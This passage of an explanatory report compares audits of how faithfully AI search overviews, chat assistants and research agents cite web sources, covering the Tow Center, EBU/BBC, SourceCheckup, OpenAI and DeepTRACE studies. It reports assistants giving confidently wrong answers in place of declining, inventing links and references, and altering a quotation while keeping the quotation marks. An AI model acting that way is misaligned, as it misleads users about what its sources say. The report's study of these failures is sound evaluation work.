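| Topic | 19 categories, half of the searches about sport | Health |
| Length of question | Three words or fewer in three-quarters of searches | Median of 31 words |
| Unit | Atomic claim, with advice left out | Paragraph or bullet point, with advice included |
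| Pages that can support it | Any page the overview cites | Only the pages cited for that statement |
| Unreadable pages | The claim stays in and may count as unsupported | The statement drops out unless another page supports it |
| Judge | Grok, which accepts broad or inferred support | HallOumi, corrected to match human coders |

The topic alone explains little. In the first audit, health was the best category, with 5% of claims unsupported. That figure comes from 74 overviews on trending health searches, which are probably easier than HealthBench's questions, but it doesn't suggest that health answers in general are badly supported.

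Agnoli and colleagues point to the simpler questions in the first audit, but question length had only a small effect in their own data. When they kept only single questions of 44 words or fewer, the support rate before correction rose from 47.1% to 49.9%. Support was also somewhat higher, at 52.2%, for the questions with the fewest marking criteria. It could still be higher for searches of two or three words than for anything in their sample.

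The two audits handle unreadable pages differently, which makes the gap between their unsupported rates look smaller than it is. In the first, missing social media pages leave some claims without support, which raises the rate. The second excludes statements that might have been found unsupported, which lowers the rate.

The remaining differences are all in the expected direction. Whole sentences fail more often than single claims, and a strict judge raises the failure rate further. Xu and colleagues count "vague" claims as supported, and the examples in Grok's instructions are generous. In one, a claim that a phone has a better camera counts as supported even though the source mentions only hardware upgrades. One of 20 "clear" verdicts was faulty. If that rate is typical, only about 80% of claims had literal support (0.846 × 0.95).

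The table shows the share of sentences with at least one unsupported claim for each combination of these two choices, assuming that claims go wrong independently.

| Claims per sentence | Broad support accepted (11% of claims fail) | Literal support required (20% fail) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 20% |
| 2 | 21% | 36% |
| 3 | 30% | 49% |

The first audit's data could therefore produce a rate close to 43% if each sentence contained two or three claims and the judge were strict. This is only an illustration. Errors cluster, which would lower the figures. A health statement with several sentences also passes if half of its sentences pass, and the human coders may have accepted some inferences.

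Advice widens the gap further if it tends to be poorly supported. The recommendation to keep the child awake counts as an error in the health audit, but Xu and colleagues would not have extracted it as a claim.

The audits' different rules about which pages count as support for a claim could matter as much as anything above. If an overview cites eight pages and takes a dosage from the third but links it to the first, the dosage passes the first audit and fails the second. Neither paper measures how often this happens.

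Oumi tested Gemini 3 only weeks before Xu and colleagues did, using short questions from many fields. It also counted claims, yet found 33% unsupported. A high rate therefore doesn't depend on health questions, long questions or the later model. Oumi's questions were deliberately difficult, and its test was stricter because it compared each claim only with the text fragments that Google's links highlight, not the whole page.

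The 11% is closer to the chance that none of an overview's sources contains a given claim, while the 43% is closer to the chance that the links beside a health statement don't confirm it. Both teams have released their data and code, so other researchers could apply each audit's rules to the other's overviews and measure how much of the gap between the two figures remains.

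## Chat assistants and research agents that cite the web

A chat assistant with web access, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity, searches the web and links to pages in its answer. A research agent runs many searches, reads dozens of pages and writes a long report. In 2025, journalists found significant faults in 45% of assistants' answers about the news. An audit of research agents that year reported unsupported statements at rates from 12.5% to 97.5%, although some of those rates are doubtful. The companies have since replaced most of these models, and the studies of newer ones cover narrower tasks.

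*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A working link shows only that the source exists.

### Whether the source exists

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a March 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and pasted an excerpt from each article into eight AI search tools. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

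The tools generally gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined to answer. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. The tools invented some links, and other links led to copies of the article on other sites. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee an accurate citation.

Few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, so the test doesn't estimate how often ordinary answers go wrong. Some of the publishers also block AI companies' crawlers, and a tool that respects the block may be unable to find the article and should then say so. This makes the task largely a test of abstention. It does resemble post-rationalisation, in which a system already has the words and looks for a page to cite for them.

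Invented references seem to be rare in newer models, at least in medicine. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study by Shin and colleagues, who had three models write 270 cardiology review articles with web search switched on. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, an index of medical papers. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Only 0.6% of the problems were fabrications, or roughly a dozen references. In 77% of the problems, the reference had a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article.

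A wrong number sends the reader to the wrong paper, but the intended paper may well support the claim. The count therefore doesn't establish that these errors are real papers cited for claims they never made, as Yesil Science describes them. These errors are also fairly easy to catch. A language model prompted to verify references found 60 of the 62 faulty ones in a test set of 270, and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208.

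Hallucination rates vary even more among complete research systems than among models. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi and colleagues compared six systems that write medical papers and found rates from 2.9% to 36.8%.

### News answers in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a much larger test of ordinary questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added. For each, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

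| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

More than half of the answers with a significant sourcing issue came from Gemini. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers would have a significant issue of any kind, and about 18% would have a significant sourcing issue. The assistants differed much less in accuracy, with significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of each one's answers.

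The 31% is a share of whole answers, and "sourcing" covers citing a page that doesn't support the claim, giving no source at all, and describing falsely or vaguely where something came from, so the figure isn't a rate of unsupported claims.

The examples include different kinds of error. In late May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April, and cited a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. That answer was both incorrect and unfaithful. Copilot's error came from relying on an old source. It told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

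Of the 1,053 answers that contained a quotation, 12% had a significant issue with its accuracy. Perplexity, for instance, changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" into "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.

Error rates also varied with the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Pages about a developing story disagree because journalists wrote them on different days, and the assistants often merged them. Yet the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones on local topics.

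Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which probably made the task harder and which few users would write. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical Radio France programme and linked to a video from a British newspaper. It might have found a straightforward news report if it had been free to choose its sources. The raters also worked for broadcasters that want tighter rules for AI companies, although they were well placed to notice when an assistant had misrepresented their own reporting.

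The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its results improved in the later test. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop too large to be chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The BBC had used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first test, so the switch to free versions may have masked some of the improvement.

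The EBU does not appear to have published a repeat study. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures describe assistants that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The closest later test is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and scored the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. However, chatbots sometimes gave outdated policies or figures as current, and they presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. The results can't be compared with the EBU's rates because the questions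 and scoring differed. Repeating the questions also exposed some inconsistent answers, which asking each question only once cannot reveal.

### Medical answers: responses and statements

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. The team, which includes the three researchers behind ClashEval, checked the citations with a program called SourceCheckup. In the study's best-known result, between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that their sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one such statement.

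An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), explains the method. GPT-4 writes a question based on a web page, such as a Mayo Clinic article or a post on a Reddit medical forum. The model under test gives a short answer and a list of sources. GPT-4 then splits the answer into statements and compares each one with every source. A statement counts as supported if at least one source supports it, even if the model listed that source for a different statement. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time.

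The upper end of the range is weak evidence about retrieval, because only one of the five models in the 2024 version could search the web. The others wrote their references from memory, and only 40% to 70% of their web addresses opened a valid page. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, searching eliminated dead links but still left up to 30% of statements unsupported.

These unsupported statements probably cluster in the same answers. In a sample that a doctor checked for the earlier version, answers contained about 4.6 statements each. If 30% of statements were unsupported, independently of one another, about 81% of answers of that length would contain at least one, compared with the nearly half that did. The comparison is rough because the sample came from a different model, but it suggests that one poor set of sources often leaves several statements in the same answer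 unsupported.

### OpenAI's figures for real conversations

An AI company can test its models on what users actually ask, while outside researchers have to invent or collect questions. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart the company published with GPT-5 in 2025, gives these figures.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
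|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, standard | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The newer reasoning model made about a third as many errors per claim as o3. But the chart measures whether claims are correct, not whether the linked pages support them.

The rate for responses counts only major errors. This helps explain why, for the reasoning version of GPT-5, it is barely higher than the rate for claims, even though each response contains several claims.

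Public tests give lower error rates than real conversations. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the reasoning version of GPT-5 has a rate of about 1% on three standard question sets, and o3 about 5%. In real conversations, the error rate per claim was more than four times as high for GPT-5 and more than twice as high for o3. A developer who relied on the public tests would underestimate errors in real use.

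OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests hallucination on conversations that users had flagged. These are probably harder than average, so a hallucination rate measured on them would not be directly comparable with the earlier series.

### DeepTRACE: auditing research agents

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited nine search assistants and research agents in August 2025. They used 303 questions: 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A program split each answer into statements and filled in two grids. One records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources actually support it, as judged by GPT-5. Two of the measures are

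citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations,

unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ all relevant statements.

Citation accuracy is stricter than ALCE's citation precision, because a page gets no credit if it supports a statement only in combination with another page. The second measure is more lenient about links, because support from any source on the list counts. "Relevant" is meant to exclude statements such as greetings and closing remarks. On debated issues, Venkit and colleagues also call an answer one-sided unless it contains statements both for and against.

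| System | Statements per answer | Relevant | Unsupported | Citation accuracy | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 34.9 | 41.1% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 12.4% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| You.com deep research | 52.7 | 45.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 13.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
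| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 22.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

GPT-5's research agent did best on every measure here, but its reports are so long that a typical one would still contain about 15 unsupported statements (141.6 × 0.875 × 0.125). The same calculation gives about eight for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. A reader who wants to remove every unsupported statement therefore has more to find in the agent's report, even though each statement in it is more reliable.

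Some of the other figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's reports have about 0.2 citations per statement, or six per report, and 58% of those citations are accurate, so each report should contain a few supported statements. But if 97.5% of the roughly seven relevant statements in each report are unsupported, only one report in six contains a relevant statement with support. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations belong to statements that the judge labelled irrelevant. The judge also gave that label to 88% of the statements in Gemini's reports, far more than greetings and closing remarks could account for. Citation accuracy doesn't depend on this label, so it is the safer measure for comparing the agents.

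There are also smaller reasons for caution. For GPT-5's agent, the table lists exactly 87.5% for three measures and 12.5% for a fourth, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. On 100 checks of support, the judge's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.62, which is only moderate agreement. GPT-5 also judged answers from its own model family, although GPT-5 with web search still had the lowest citation accuracy in the table. The program could not open about 15% of the cited pages, so a statement that relied on one of them could count as unsupported.

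An answer can be one-sided even if its sources support every sentence. One of the questions was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An agent that searches for reasons and reports them accurately will list arguments for only one side. When the researchers phrased the same debate both ways, GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers in opposite directions. Each answer arguably did what the user asked, but a user who already holds a view would get a well-referenced report in its favour and no sign that a different wording would have produced the opposite.

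### How an unsupported note spreads

DeepTRACE assesses only the finished report, so it cannot show at which step an error entered. Mishra and colleagues give a formula for the working memory that shapes an agent's later searches. If M(t) is the memory at step t and c(t) is a conclusion that the agent draws at that step, then

M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ {c(t)}.

The conclusion is stored in memory with the retrieved pages, and the formula does not distinguish conclusions that the pages support from those they don't.

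Suppose someone asks an agent why loans at the Tarn Street library fell in 2019 and what to do about it.

| Step | What the agent retrieves | The note it stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A council page: loans fell by a fifth in 2019, and the library shortened its Saturday hours that year | Loans fell because of the shorter hours |
| 2 | A study of another town, found by searching for the effect of shorter hours | Loans fell there after libraries cut their hours |
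| 3 | A budget, found by searching for the cost of longer hours | Restoring the Saturday hours would cost £9,000 a year |

The council page doesn't give a cause, so the first note is unsupported. The notes from steps 2 and 3 are faithful to their sources, but the agent ran those searches only because it relied on the first note. It doesn't look for other explanations, so it misses the library's annual report, which mentions that the building closed for three months of repairs. The final report recommends spending £9,000 a year. A claim-by-claim check would find one unsupported statement among several supported ones, but the whole recommendation depends on it.

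How far such errors spread depends on whether the agent recovers. Suppose that a note has a 5% chance of being unsupported if the previous note was sound, and a chance b if it was not. If p(t) is the probability that note t is unsupported, then

p(t+1) = 0.05 · (1 − p(t)) + b · p(t).

Suppose a research agent writes ten notes in sequence, and the first has a 5% chance of being unsupported. Each later note has the same 5% chance if the note before it was supported, and a chance b if it wasn't. If earlier errors have no effect (b = 0.05), the tenth note also has a 5% chance of being unsupported. That chance rises to about 9% if b = 0.5, and to 40% if the agent never recovers from an error (b = 1). In all three cases, 40% of ten-note runs contain at least one unsupported note, so that figure alone doesn't show the large difference in quality. Checking each note against its page before the next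 search would lower both the 5% and b.

These probabilities are invented, and none of the audits above measured them for a commercial agent. Zhou and colleagues found many unsupported reasoning steps in small open agents, but larger agents may do better.

### Compared with search engines and people

An assistant's error rate is more informative when compared with that of whatever the user would otherwise consult. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports such a comparison by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The test concerns falsehoods planted by governments, so it doesn't contradict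 the EBU's findings on everyday news, but it suggests that going back to a list of links would not always leave users better informed.

Comparisons with human writers are scarcer. The Vals AI report on legal research included lawyers, but the Tow Center, the EBU, SourceCheckup and DeepTRACE did not ask people to do the same work. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* offers a partial baseline, with fabrication rates of 16.7 per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other types. The 270 AI-written cardiology reviews had a far higher rate, with roughly a dozen invented references, but they were unedited drafts, whereas the published papers had passed through authors, reviewers and editors. The published papers are also not a purely human baseline, because their fabrication rate rose steeply in 2024 and the researchers suspect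 that language models contributed.

The same uncertainty affects individual scandals. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) described a report by the consulting firm KPMG as full of AI hallucinations and included a warning from GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, about invented citations. It is not known which tool produced the faulty references, whether it had searched the web, or what checks KPMG's staff made. The case can't count as evidence about research agents, because a chatbot writing references from memory could have produced the same result.
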